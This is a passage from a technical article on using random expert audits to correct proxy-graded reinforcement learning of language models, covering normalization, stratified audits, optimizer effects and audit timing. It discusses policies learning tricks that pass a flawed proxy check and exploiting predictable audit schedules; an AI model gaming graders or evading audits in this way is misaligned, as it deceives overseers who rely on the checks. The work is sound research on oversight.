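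The lemma assumes that every output has a reward, whether audited or not. If the code compares audited responses only with each other, the relevant probability is that both responses in a pair are audited. For a given pair in a minibatch of 64, this probability is 1/1,024 if each response is audited independently with probability 1/32, but 1/2,016 if exactly two responses are audited.

In *PAIR*, Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a method that starts many responses, finishes a random selection, and compares the finished ones. They measured each estimator's bias over 50,000 random selections from a fixed set of responses. Weighting by each response's own probability of being finished gave a bias of 0.0094. Weighting by the probability of finishing both responses in a pair reduced it to 0.0019.

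### Dividing by the expected or the realized number

Training code often averages over however many samples it has. For audits, this multiplies the corrections by N/n instead of 1/p, where N is the number of outputs in the minibatch, n is the number audited, and p is the audit probability. If every output is equally likely to be audited, scaling by N/n gives the right correction on average across minibatches with at least one audit. Minibatches with no audits get zero correction, and the others are not scaled up to compensate, so the overall average correction is too small.

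With independent audits, 87% of minibatches of 64 contain at least one audited sample, so the corrections average 87% of their proper size. The proxy rewards keep their full size, so an accepted error receives an average reward of +0.13 instead of 0. If the code divides separately within each group of 16, 40% of groups contain an audited sample, and the average reward for an accepted error rises to +0.60.

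Dividing by the expected number of audits avoids this bias because minibatches with many audits make up for those with none. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes code for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. The code selects examples independently, divides by the expected number selected, and fills an empty minibatch with dummy examples that have zero gradient.

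If audit probabilities differ, the corresponding shortcut is to weight each audited output by 1/πᵢ and divide by the total weight. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, gives the approximate bias as −Cov(y, v)/E[n], where y is the quantity to average, v is the average audit probability divided by the output's own, and E[n] is the expected number of audits. The bias disappears if all probabilities are equal and shrinks as audits increase, but it can still matter with only 8 audits. For example, if the code independently audits the 128 accepted outputs with probability 3/64 and the 128 rejected ones with probability 1/64, the estimated average expert reward would be about 0.04 too high by this formula, against a true value of 0.45.

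This bias can come with lower noise. When Nomand and colleagues divided by the total weight, the mean squared error of their gradient fell from 0.145 to 0.139, but average accuracy after training was slightly lower (48.8% versus 49.2%).

With a fixed count, the actual number always equals the expected number, so dividing by either gives the same result. The same is true of quotas. In the minibatch with 40 accepted and 24 rejected outputs, the weights of the two audited outputs always add up to 64.

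### How much noise a fixed count removes

Let xᵢ be what output i contributes to a total when an audit takes place, before scaling by 1/p. With independent audits, the variance of the estimated total is ((1 − p)/p) Σ xᵢ². With a fixed count it is

((1 − p)/p) × N/(N − 1) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average contribution. *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* (2024) derived equivalent formulas for choosing training examples. For large N, independent draws have 1 + μ²/σ² times the variance of a fixed count, as *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) showed, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the contributions. A fixed count removes the noise that comes from having more or fewer audits than usual. This noise matters only if the contributions have a nonzero average.

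In this example, the running batch of 256 is a single minibatch with 8 expected audits, and its total expert reward is 115. The table gives the variance of the estimate of that total.

| Audit design | Verdict-only reward | Corrected proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits at 1/32 | 3,565 | 403 |
| Exactly 8 of the 256 outputs | 1,971 | 384 |
| Exactly 4 of 128 accepted and 4 of 128 rejected outputs | 365 | 365 |

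Fixing the count of audited samples reduces the variance of the verdict-only reward by 45% and that of the corrected proxy by 5%. With quotas by proxy verdict, the two rewards have the same variance, because their contributions within each stratum differ by a constant, which adds no noise when the quota is fixed.

A fixed audit count helps the gradient less, because each reward multiplies a different score vector and the contributions partly cancel. For the corrected proxy, only the 13 accepted errors contribute audit noise, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a fixed count can remove at most 13/256 of the gradient variance in any direction, or about 5%. For the verdict-only reward, the limit is 115/256, or 45%. Quotas also cannot replace the proxy here, because a constant difference in reward becomes a different vector for each output.

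The available experiments are about selecting training data rather than selecting audits. For privately trained image classifiers, *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* reports an average accuracy of 63.87% with fixed-size minibatches and 61.57% with independent selection, over five runs each. The paper conjectures that the gain comes from lower gradient variance. When Nomand and colleagues finished a fixed number of responses, the gradient's mean squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 under independent selection. For a developer with a good proxy, the main practical benefit of fixing the number of audits per batch is probably a steady workload for the experts. With independent audits, that number averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2.8.

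### Whole groups or single responses

By the lemma, auditing whole groups at the same rate changes only the noise. Let xᵢ now be the vector (eᵢ − gᵢ)(sᵢ − s̄), which is the contribution of response i's correction to the gradient. If the code audits each response independently, the gradient variance is ((1 − p)/p) Σ ‖xᵢ‖². If it audits whole groups independently, the sum is instead over groups, and each term is the squared length of the group's total vector. Whole-group audits are therefore less noisy when the corrections in a group cancel, and noisier when they point the same way.

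Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are accepted errors. Under full auditing they all earn 0, so their centered advantages are 0. The advantages are also 0 if the code audits whole groups, because all 16 responses earn −31 when the group is audited and +1 when it isn't. If the code audits only one response, that response earns −31 and the other 15 earn +1. The group mean is then −1, so the audited response has an advantage of −30 and each of the others has +2. The update makes those 15 errors more likely, although the expert would have rejected them too.

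Suppose 4 of the 16 responses use the same trick and the expert would approve the other 12. Audits of single responses usually catch the four errors in different steps, while a whole-group audit catches them all at once. If the trick moves all four score vectors in the same direction, whole-group audits have four times the variance in that direction.

Li and colleagues measured one part of this noise at a LeetCode checkpoint, using a rule that audits only part of each group. They shuffled which of a group's accepted errors received the penalty and calculated how this changed the update's effect on the overall probability of accepted errors. The typical change from shuffling was 2.2 times the average effect of the update in one set of batches and 0.85 times in another. With whole-group audits, shuffling changed nothing. They did not establish whether this noise affects the outcome of training.

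At low audit rates, whole-group auditing cannot put an audit in every minibatch. A minibatch of 64 has four groups, so auditing one group in every minibatch requires a rate of at least 1/4. A rate of 1/32 allows only one audited group per eight minibatches. The code can audit a random group in each minibatch with probability 1/8, but seven in eight minibatches will then have no audits. Auditing one group in every eighth minibatch would give the same long-run rate, but the model would train on the uncorrected proxy in between, and the policy would already have changed by the time the correction arrived.

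### Ways to introduce bias

Suppose the code chooses 8 outputs to audit from the whole batch and copies them into all four minibatches so that each one contains audits. Each audited output then counts four times, while each unaudited output counts once. The average reward for an accepted error becomes (31 × 1 − 4 × 31)/32, or about −2.9, instead of 0. Giving each copy a weight of 1/4 brings the average back to 0.

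Dropping minibatches that have no audits also distorts the average. With independent audits, an output in one of the remaining minibatches has an audit probability of about 1/28, not 1/32. If the code still multiplies by 32, an accepted error in these minibatches gets an average reward of −0.15. If the code drops unaudited groups of 16 instead, the average for an accepted error in the remaining groups is −1.5. Redrawing a minibatch until it contains an audit has the same effect as dropping minibatches without audits. Nomand and colleagues rule out redrawing unless the code updates the probabilities, and they count an empty draw as a zero contribution.

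Li and colleagues tested training on only the audited groups in Countdown-Code, an environment of arithmetic puzzles. They chose the groups with their low-pass budgeted audits, not at random. In a single run, accepted errors nearly disappeared, and correctness late in training was 43.9%, against 43.2% when unaudited groups stayed in the update. However, responses late in training averaged 1,148 tokens instead of 749, and 34.4% of responses to new problems gave no answer, almost always because they reached the length limit.

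If audits take an hour and the code trains on unaudited outputs immediately while holding audited ones back, the corrections arrive after the policy has changed. A deadline for audits can be worse, because experts may need longer to recognize a well-hidden error. If they finish in time only half the time, the error's effective audit probability falls from 1/32 to 1/64. With a correction factor of 32, an output containing the error then still earns an average reward of +0.5. Waiting for every verdict in the batch avoids this bias but slows training.

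Quotas can also make audits predictable, which causes bias when the model can predict that a particular output will not be audited. If the code always audits the shortest response in each stratum, for example, longer errors always keep their proxy reward. In a small neural network experiment with fixed sets of audited outputs, Moya and colleagues found that the final probability of accepted errors was lower when the audited set covered more of them at the start. Drawing randomly within each stratum, after the model has produced its outputs, gives every error a chance of being audited. The model may still learn that one prompt type is audited less often than another, but this does not create bias because the scaling factor is larger where audits are rarer.

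## Normalizing advantages without shrinking the audited samples

In one group from the running example, the proxy accepts 8 responses, one of them wrong, and rejects the other 8. When an audit catches the error, that response's reward drops to −31, which group standard-deviation normalization turns into an advantage of −3.74. Making the audited correction a hundred times larger would only change the advantage to −3.75, because no normalized advantage in a group of K responses can exceed (K − 1)/√K in size, which is 3.75 for 16 responses. Scaling by 1/p therefore stops working once the code divides by the group's standard deviation.

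A developer can leave out the division, divide by a number that the audits cannot change, or correct the advantages after normalizing them. Normalizing audited and unaudited outputs separately does not help, because the proxy then dominates the update.

### The limit on a normalized advantage

Li and colleagues prove the limit in a few lines. Let uᵢ be response i's reward minus the group mean, and let σ be the group's standard deviation, so the squares of the uⱼ sum to (K − 1)σ².

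1. The deviations add up to zero, so uᵢ is minus the sum of the other K − 1 deviations.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, uᵢ² is at most K − 1 times the sum of the other squares, which is (K − 1)σ² − uᵢ².
3. Rearranging gives |uᵢ|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K.

Some code divides by K instead of K − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes the limit √(K − 1), or 3.87 for 16 responses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a single correct response among 16 already gets an advantage of this size from ordinary rewards. A single failure among 15 successes gets a negative advantage of the same size. A caught error should count 32 times, but it can never count for more than that one ordinary failure.

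Li and colleagues give an example using the settings from their Countdown-Code experiments. Each group has 8 responses, the audit rate is 0.28, accepted responses earn 1.2, and ordinary failures earn 0.2. An accepted error should earn −0.8 on average, so one caught by an audit receives 1.2 − 2/0.28 ≈ −5.94. The example group has four accepted errors and four ordinary failures, and the audits catch one of the errors.

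| Response | Corrected reward | Normalized advantage | Advantage as the correction grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | −5.94 | −2.42 | −2.47 |
| Each of 3 uncaught errors | 1.2 | +0.59 | +0.35 |
| Each of 4 failures | 0.2 | +0.17 | +0.35 |

Li and colleagues measure the overall push on errors by the "advantage mass on errors," the sum of the errors' advantages divided by the group size. It averages +0.016 over the audits, compared with −0.468 under a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. The audits nearly cancel the push toward errors, whereas a full audit would reverse it. With centered advantages, random audits and a full audit both give −0.25.

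Lower audit rates make this worse, because the advantages change only when an audit catches an error. At a rate of 1/32, audits of this group catch at least one error in 12% of draws. Li and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, at this rate, the average advantage mass on errors stays above +0.35 no matter what reward a caught error receives.

In the group from the running example, the accepted error has an advantage of +0.97 when no audit catches it and an average advantage of +0.82. Under full auditing, its advantage would be −0.85. No penalty can make the average negative unless the audit rate exceeds about 21%. Normalization does less damage when audits are frequent. Li and colleagues mention a group of two responses, an accepted error and a failure, in which a large enough correction makes the error's average advantage negative once the audit rate exceeds one half.

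Catching an error also distorts the advantages of the other responses. Before the audit, the correct responses in the running example's group have advantages of +0.97 and the failures have −0.97. After the audit catches the error, the correct responses have +0.32 and the failures have +0.19, so the update makes the failures more likely and hardly distinguishes them from correct answers. With centered advantages, the gap between a correct answer and a failure remains 1 whether or not an audit catches the error.

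### When rewards in a group move together

Normalizing advantages, unlike only centering them, makes the average update also depend on which outputs the code audits together. Gupta (2026) showed in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* that changing only the correlation between rewards in a group can reverse the average normalized update.

Gupta studied caches that store the results of tool calls. If a tool's output is random, a cache gives every response in the group the same draw. Each response's reward keeps the same distribution, but the rewards within the group become correlated. In Gupta's main example, a policy is equally likely to choose a safe action that always earns 0.9 or a risky one that earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The risky action earns less on average, so training should make the policy choose it less often.

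| Average update toward the risky action, groups of 64 | Separate draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized advantages | −0.079 | +0.298 |
| Centered advantages | −0.025 | −0.025 |

When the responses share a draw, the group contains only two different rewards. Normalization then produces advantages of the same size whether the risky action wins by 0.1 or loses by 0.9, so the average update depends only on how often that action wins (80%) or loses (20%).

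Whole-group audits create the same situation. Suppose some responses in a group use a trick that always passes the proxy, and the rest are honest failures with a reward of 0. If the code audits whole groups at a rate of 1/32, every use of the trick earns −31 in an audited group and +1 in any other. The trick's average reward is still 0, so a centered update does not favor it over honest failure. By Gupta's formula, a normalized update favors the trick about 94% (31/32 − 1/32) as strongly as it would without audits.

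Independent draws help only in large groups. In Gupta's example with independent draws, the average normalized update is +0.112 for groups of 8 and +0.006 for groups of 16, both in the wrong direction. It becomes negative, the correct direction, at groups of 32. Rare audits probably need much larger groups, since at an audit rate of 1/32, a group of 32 has only one audit on average.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the unit of auditing determines whether training reinforces or discourages errors on average. A group of 16 responses has 8 accepted errors, 2 correct responses and 6 failures. The audit rate is 40%, and a caught error receives a fixed reward of −11.5. The average advantage mass on errors is +0.033 if the code audits whole groups and −0.149 if it audits responses independently. If a caught error instead receives a reward of 0, auditing whole groups does slightly better,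 at +0.116 against +0.132 for independent audits. When a developer keeps normalization, the choice between the two therefore affects the average advantage as well as the noise.

### Subtracting the mean only

The simplest fix is to center the rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the group from the running example, the accepted error then has an advantage of +0.5 when no audit catches it and −29.5 when one does. The average is (31 × 0.5 − 29.5)/32 = −0.4375, the same as under a full audit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the division as the normal procedure in TRL, a widely used training library, and gives `scale_rewards=False` as the way to turn it off.

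Some methods compare each response with the mean of the other responses in its group rather than the mean of the whole group. In a group of K responses, this leave-one-out advantage is K/(K − 1) times the ordinary centered advantage, because removing a response from its own baseline moves the baseline away from it by a fixed proportion. For groups of 16, the factor is 16/15. Nomand and colleagues proved that the leave-one-out advantage gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward, and that using the group mean scales this estimate down to (K − 1)/K of its size. Both versions preserve the average over audits. Under plain gradient descent with groups of 16, raising the learning rate by 7% for the group-mean version makes the two identical.

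Leaving out the division by the standard deviation changes which prompts influence training most. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing gives a lone success among 16 responses an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.97 for a success in an evenly split group. El Mansouri and colleagues note that dividing makes training more stable but introduces a difficulty bias, meaning that a prompt's weight depends on how often the policy succeeds at it. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches without audits, training a model with half a billion parameters on mathematics. Centering alone worked about as well in that setting. Standard GRPO averaged 34.24% over eight benchmarks, and Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and another by response length, averaged 34.23%.

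If rewards are random and have nothing to do with the responses, the true gradient is zero and performance should stay flat. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that it did with leave-one-out methods but not with PPO or GRPO. Clipping is a more likely explanation than normalization, which is probably not the cause. When every response in a group has the same reward distribution, the normalized advantages also average zero by symmetry. A random-reward test can therefore miss the problem with audits, which arises because accepted errors and correct answers have different reward distributions.

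### Dividing by a scale that the audits cannot change

A developer may still want to control the size of the advantages, for instance to keep the learning rate stable when rewards change. Dividing centered advantages by a positive number s introduces no bias if s does not depend on the current verdicts. The average advantage is then (eᵢ − ē)/s, which equals the full-audit advantage on the same scale.

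The current batch's standard deviation is not a suitable divisor, even though a batch is much larger than a group. In the running example, catching a single error raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.50 to 2.03, so the code shrinks the steps with corrections most. An accepted error then earns, on average, about 70% as much as a correct output.

A running average over earlier batches avoids this, as long as the code computes the advantages before it adds the current batch to the average. If the code adds the batch first, and that batch makes up 10% of the running variance, an accepted error earns about 9% as much as a correct output instead of nothing. This mistake would be easy to overlook because the running value changes little from one step to the next.

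The running value can estimate the standard deviation of the expert rewards rather than that of the corrected rewards. In the example, the expert rewards have a standard deviation of 0.50, while the corrected rewards have a long-run standard deviation of 1.35, mostly because of audit noise. Dividing by 1.35 makes the steps 2.7 times smaller than dividing by 0.50 would. For rewards of 0 and 1, the code can compute the estimate as √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average corrected reward over recent steps. Over 50 steps, m is accurate to about 0.01 if the policy has not changed much. If the policy has changed more, the scale is somewhat outdated, but the direction of the average update is still right.

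These scales are the same for all prompts. To keep a separate scale for each prompt, the code can divide by the standard deviation of the group's proxy rewards, which is available before any verdict arrives. In the group from the running example, this is 0.516, close to the 0.512 that a full audit would give. The average update then equals the full-audit update with the same proxy-based scales. It still differs from a fully audited GRPO update, and the difference grows as the proxy gets worse.

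A proxy-based scale needs a lower limit. If the proxy accepts all 16 responses, the standard deviation is zero, and the code divides by only the small constant added to prevent division by zero. Li and colleagues set this constant to 10⁻⁶ in one environment and 10⁻⁴ in the other. A caught error in such a group would have a centered advantage of −30, and dividing that by 10⁻⁶ would destroy the run. A natural lower limit is 0.25, the smallest standard deviation of a group of 16 that contains both accepted and rejected responses. Skipping the groups with zero standard deviation instead would leave their accepted errors uncorrected.

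One reason to prefer a scale fixed before the policy samples the responses is that, unlike a proxy-based scale, it also avoids the bias that group standard-deviation normalization has even under full auditing. Nomand and colleagues point out that this bias arises because the numerator and the denominator depend on the same rewards.

The scale has to multiply the full corrected reward, both its sign and its size. Wang and colleagues' SignBalance estimator gives every correct response the same positive constant and gives the wrong responses an equal total negative weight. In their comparison it averaged 36.61%, against 34.24% for GRPO. But it uses only the sign of the reward, so it would treat a corrected reward of −31 like any other failure. In the group from the running example, the accepted error would still receive an average advantage of +0.94 times the constant.

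### Normalizing audited and unaudited samples separately

If the −31 distorts the other advantages, one could normalize the expert rewards of audited outputs separately from the proxy rewards of all other outputs. This would avoid extreme values, and nothing would need scaling by 1/p.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, analysed this kind of normalization for AI agents that use a search engine. They divided the responses to each prompt into strata, for example by the number of searches, and normalized within each stratum. They proved that with many samples the average update is

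Σₖ pₖ/(σₖ + ε) ∇μₖ,

where pₖ is the share of responses in stratum k, μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of their rewards, and ε is a small constant.

With random audits there are two strata, and the audited outputs have the same distribution as the rest. The gradient of their mean reward is therefore the gradient of the average expert reward, ∇Jₑ. For the unaudited outputs, it is the gradient of the average proxy reward, ∇J_w. Leaving out ε, the average update is

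(p/σₑ)∇Jₑ + ((1 − p)/σ_w)∇J_w.

In the running example, both standard deviations are about 0.50. The expert's gradient therefore gets a weight of 1/32 and the proxy's gets 31/32, so an accepted error receives 97% of the reward for a correct output. Multiplying the audited rewards by 32 before normalizing makes no difference, because their standard deviation also grows by a factor of 32.

In practice the expert would have even less influence. If a group has only one audited response, that response's reward equals the audited mean, so its advantage is zero. Only about 9% of the groups of 16 have two or more audited responses. The code could pool audited responses from different prompts, but that would penalize some responses only because their prompts were hard. Zhu and colleagues stabilize small strata by blending in advantages normalized over the whole group. For audited rewards scaled by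 1/p, this would bring back the saturated advantages.

The paper reports gains of up to 11.3 points over GRPO on question-answering benchmarks, but the same reward function scores every stratum there, so this problem does not arise. With spot checks, the audited stratum has correct rewards and the unaudited stratum has rewards that may be wrong, and separate normalization weights the two by their size.

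Giving the audited outputs more weight is not enough to fix this. With a common scale and a weight of 1/p on the audited outputs, the average update is proportional to ∇Jₑ + (1 − p)∇J_w, so an accepted error is still rewarded 49% as much as a correct output. The proxy's gradient remains at any weight as long as the unaudited outputs contribute to the update.

There are two ways to remove it. The code can give the unaudited outputs a weight of zero, which leaves the verdict-only reward. Or it can also compute the proxy's gradient on the audited outputs and subtract it there:

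proxy gradient on all outputs + (1/p)(expert gradient − proxy gradient, both on audited outputs).

This is the corrected proxy written as a sum of gradients. It averages to the expert's gradient, but all its terms need the same scale. Suppose the code divided the audited corrections by the expert rewards' standard deviation and the proxy rewards by their own. In the later batch with 20 correct outputs and 108 accepted errors, these standard deviations are 0.27 and 0.50. The corrected reward would then average −1.7 instead of 0 for an accepted error, and 2 for a correct output.

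Moya and colleagues similarly keep the audits out of the reward normalizer. They compute a separate gradient estimate from the audited outputs, using leave-one-out baselines and weights of one over the audit probability. They then make this estimate orthogonal to the gradient of the proxy reward and add it to the ordinary update. The method therefore aims to make accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common, rather than to reproduce the full-audit update.

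### Correcting advantages after normalization

The remaining option keeps group standard-deviation normalization and still reproduces the update that a full audit would give. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman described this group-level advantage correction in a blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch* (October 23, 2026). They measured its variance on existing attempts by coding agents, without training a model. Li and colleagues proved that the correction is unbiased and tested it in training, where it reduced accepted errors but often lowered accuracy.

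For each group, the code does the following:

1. Compute the normalized advantages Aᵢ(w) from the proxy rewards.
2. Audit the whole group with probability q, chosen before any verdict arrives.
3. If there is an audit, compute the normalized advantages Aᵢ(e) from the expert rewards.
4. Use Âᵢ = Aᵢ(w) + (Z/q)(Aᵢ(e) − Aᵢ(w)), where Z is 1 if the group was audited and 0 otherwise.

Âᵢ is an unbiased estimate of Aᵢ(e) because normalization takes place before any random scaling. With the batch fixed, Aᵢ(w), which comes from the proxy rewards, and Aᵢ(e), which is what a full audit would give, are fixed numbers whether or not the audit happens. Only Z is random, and Z/q averages 1, so E[Âᵢ] = Aᵢ(w) + Aᵢ(e) − Aᵢ(w) = Aᵢ(e). Dividing by a standard deviation is nonlinear in the rewards, but this adds no bias because the average is taken over Z, and Âᵢ is linear in Z.

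The variance of Z/q is (1 − q)/q, so

Var(Âᵢ) = ((1 − q)/q)(Aᵢ(e) − Aᵢ(w))².

Groups where the expert agrees with the proxy on every response have no noise. In the group from the running example, the accepted error has an advantage of +0.97 by the proxy rewards and −0.85 by the expert rewards. At q = 1/32, an audit moves its advantage to 0.97 − 32 × 1.82 ≈ −57.3, far beyond the limit of 3.75. Without an audit, its advantage stays at +0.97. Its expected advantage is therefore −0.85, which matches the value from the expert rewards.

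The noise is greatest in lopsided groups. If the proxy accepts all 16 responses and one is wrong, the proxy-based advantages are all zero. A full audit would give the wrong response an advantage of −3.75, so a random audit gives it −120, compared with −30 if advantages are only centered. Normalized advantages are about twice as large as centered ones in evenly split groups, so a higher learning rate for the centered version would offset a factor of about two in this fourfold difference. The remaining factor of two comes from the extra weight normalization gives to lopsided groups.

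The method requires verdicts on the whole group, because each normalized advantage depends on all the group's rewards. If the proxy never rejects a correct output, auditing all the accepted responses is enough, but auditing only some of them would leave Aᵢ(e) unknown. With 16 groups per batch and q = 1/32, about 60% of steps have no audited group. The probability q may differ between groups as long as the code sets it without using the verdicts.

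Many trainers normalize the advantages they receive, which would undo the correction. The advantages in an unaudited group already have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they would not change. In an audited group, the trainer would divide by a standard deviation that the factor 1/q has inflated. In the running example, the accepted error's advantage would go from −57.3 back to −3.74, and its average from −0.85 to +0.82. Putting the scaled correction into the reward and normalizing once gives the same result. Li and colleagues therefore switched off the trainer's normalization. Centering again changes nothing, because the corrected advantages in each group already add up to zero.

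### The procedures compared

The table applies the three standards from the first section to the first update from a batch, with plain gradient descent and no clipping. For exact procedures, it lists the full-audit update they match on average.

| Procedure | Standard met | Full-audit update matched, or reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, then divide by the group's standard deviation | No guarantee | Advantages cannot exceed (K − 1)/√K |
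| Center only, with a group or leave-one-out mean | Exact | Centered advantages with the same kind of mean |
| Center, then divide by a constant or lagged scale | Exact; right direction if compared with unscaled centering | Centered advantages on the same scale |
| Center, then divide by the standard deviation of the group's proxy rewards | Exact | Centered advantages with proxy-based scales, not standard GRPO |
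| Center, then divide by the current batch's standard deviation | No guarantee | Catches increase the scale |
| Normalize audited and unaudited outputs separately | No guarantee | The proxy's gradient has a weight of about 1 − p |
| Same, with a common fixed scale and the proxy's gradient subtracted on audited outputs | Exact | Centered advantages on the same scale, if the code centers the corrected rewards together |
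| Group-level advantage correction | Exact | Standard GRPO advantages, including normalization |
| Group-level advantage correction, then normalize again | No guarantee | The second division cancels the factor 1/q |

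## Weighting audited samples in the parameter update

Another proposal leaves the rewards unchanged and multiplies the learning rate for the audited sample by 1/p. A caught error then has an ordinary reward of 0, and the reward code never has to process a −31. Under plain gradient descent, the update is the same as with scaled rewards. The advantage is that the factor of 32 is applied after several of the stages that could distort it. Adam still distorts it, and a step 32 times the usual length can overshoot.

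### The same step from ordinary rewards

In plain gradient descent, a response moves the parameters by αAs, where α is the learning rate, A is the advantage and s is the score vector, so multiplying α by 32 has the same effect as multiplying A by 32.

However, the larger learning rate has to multiply the right quantity. In the running example, the proxy accepts 8 of 16 responses, one of them wrong. Suppose the code replaces the caught error's reward with 0 and multiplies that response's learning rate by 32. Its advantage is 0 − 7/16 = −0.4375, which becomes −14 after the multiplication. Without an audit, its advantage is +0.5. The average over audited and unaudited cases is about +0.05, so training still slightly reinforces the error, while a full audit would give −0.4375.

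The larger rate belongs on the change that an audit makes:

1. Update on the proxy advantages of all responses at the ordinary rate α.
2. Recompute the centered advantages with expert rewards for the audited responses, and subtract the proxy advantages.
3. Apply these differences at the rate α/p.

For the caught error, the difference is −0.4375 − 0.5 = −0.9375. Multiplying this by 32 and adding the proxy advantage gives −29.5, the same as with the scaled reward. The advantages of the other 15 responses each rise by 2 because the group mean falls. A developer who wants an audit to affect only the audited response can set each response's baseline to the mean proxy reward of the other responses. Audits don't change that baseline, so the average update equals the full-audit update with the same baseline.

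Both placements of the factor have precedents in contextual bandits, where a learner picks one action per situation and sees only that action's reward. *Taming the Monster* (2014) divides the observed reward by the probability of the chosen action and assigns zero to all other actions. *Online Statistical Inference for Contextual Bandits via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) instead weights each gradient step by the inverse probability or its square root, or leaves it unweighted. The square root would reduce noise in audits too, but at an audit rate of 1/32 it would shrink the average correction to 18% of its proper size.

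### What the larger learning rate avoids

If rewards stay between 0 and 1, limiting them to the range −5 to 5 does not change them, and running reward statistics contain no audit noise. The group-level advantage correction applies the same idea one stage later by multiplying changes in normalized advantages by 1/q.

PPO's value network also benefits, because scaled rewards would give it targets such as −31. With squared error, the network would still learn the correct average from these noisy targets, but a loss that limits the influence of large errors would bias its predictions. The Huber loss, for example, has a gradient that stops growing once the prediction is off by more than 1. An accepted error gets, on average, 31 targets of +1 for every target of −31, so the prediction V settles where 31(1 − V) = 1, at about 0.97 instead of the correct average of 0.

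Applying the factor to the loss avoids this. Let L(V, r) be the loss for predicting V when the reward is r. The code can use

L(V, wᵢ) + (mᵢ/p)(L(V, eᵢ) − L(V, wᵢ)),

with wᵢ, eᵢ and mᵢ as in the corrected proxy. This averages to L(V, eᵢ) for any loss, because the random factor multiplies the finished loss and never passes through it.

Without a proxy, the choice between weighting the regression and weighting its targets matters even under squared error. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) lists both methods. Applied to audits, importance-weighted regression gives each audited output a gradient proportional to (V − eᵢ)/p, while regression with importance-weighted targets uses V − mᵢeᵢ/p for every output. Their audit noise is 31(V − eᵢ)² and 31eᵢ² respectively, the same as for the general reward formula with guesses of V and 0. As the predictions improve, the noise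 shrinks toward zero with weighted regression but stays the same with weighted targets.

### What Adam does to a rare large gradient

Adam receives only the gradient. It cannot distinguish a scaled reward from a scaled loss, so both versions lead to the same step. In the notation of *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026), Adam's running averages of the gradient g and of g² are

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

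Each parameter moves by the learning rate times mₜ/(√vₜ + ε), where ε is a small constant. (Here m is the average gradient, not the audit indicator.)

If every gradient becomes 32 times larger, so do mₜ and √vₜ, and the step hardly changes. With the verdict-only reward and a single audit rate, the factor 1/p therefore cancels almost completely, which is harmless because it affected only the step length. With the corrected proxy, the factor determines how much a caught error counts against the proxy rewards, so losing part of it changes the direction of the update.

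Suppose one parameter controls a trick that appears once per batch. Its gradient is +1 when no audit catches the trick and −31 when one does, which averages to 0. After a long stretch without catches, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, is about 1. With β₂ = 0.99, a catch raises v to 0.99 + 0.01 × 961 ≈ 10.6. If β₁ = 0.9, the catch undoes about 10 ordinary steps instead of 31. With β₂ = 0.999, it undoes about 22. Li and colleagues used β₂ = 0.99 on LeetCode and 0.999 on Countdown-Code.

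Adam's denominator also stays high after the catch has stopped moving the parameter. At β₁ = 0.9, a catch's influence on m halves within 7 steps, while its influence on v takes 69 steps to halve at β₂ = 0.99 and 693 at β₂ = 0.999. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) shows that a rare large gradient can suppress ordinary updates in this way, and that another can renew the effect before it has decayed.

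The paper's critical case is an event of probability ρ and size about 1/√ρ, which adds about the same amount to the average of v whatever the value of ρ. Inverse-probability scaling produces events of size 1/ρ, which add more to the average as audits become rarer. In the one-parameter example, v averages 31 at an audit rate of 1/32 and 255 at 1/256, making ordinary steps about 6 and 16 times shorter than without audits. Raising the learning rate would offset the shorter steps for this parameter, but it would also speed up parameters that the corrections don't affect.

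Once catches arrive regularly, the denominator changes less from step to step, so the bias shrinks. At β₂ = 0.99, the trick in the example keeps a little more than a tenth of its proxy reward on average. If all 13 accepted errors in the running batch move the same parameter, a third of steps include a catch, and each error keeps only about 1% of its proxy reward.

The problem is much worse at the start of training. *Adam* (2014) corrects both averages for having started at zero, which makes the first step g/|g|, the sign of the gradient. With the 13 errors on one parameter, the first step goes toward the errors 66% of the time and away from them 34% of the time, always by the same distance, so the larger size of the rarer gradients has no effect. A developer who adds audits partway through training may therefore prefer to keep the old optimizer state, though Li and colleagues began their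 LeetCode runs with a fresh one.

### Placing the correction around the optimizer

Protecting the factor of 32 by applying it after Adam would enlarge the rest of the step along with the correction. Adam produces one step for the whole batch, and most of that step comes from earlier gradients stored in m.

A better solution is to divide by a denominator from earlier steps, and to do so before averaging the gradients:

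mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ/(√vₜ₋₁ + ε).

The code moves the parameters by the learning rate times mₜ and only then adds gₜ² to v. The current audits therefore cannot change vₜ₋₁, and no later step divides this gradient again. On average, its total contribution equals what a full audit would contribute with the same denominators. Using vₜ₋₁ in ordinary Adam would not be enough, because m would carry this gradient into later steps whose denominators include its square. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* mentions AdaShift and ADOPT, published optimizers that also change the timing between a gradient and its normalization.

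| Where the factor 1/p enters | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward | Passes through every reward-processing step, then Adam |
| Loss or per-sample learning rate, before Adam | Avoids reward processing, but enters Adam's denominator |
| Adam's finished step | Also enlarges proxy terms and gradients from earlier batches |
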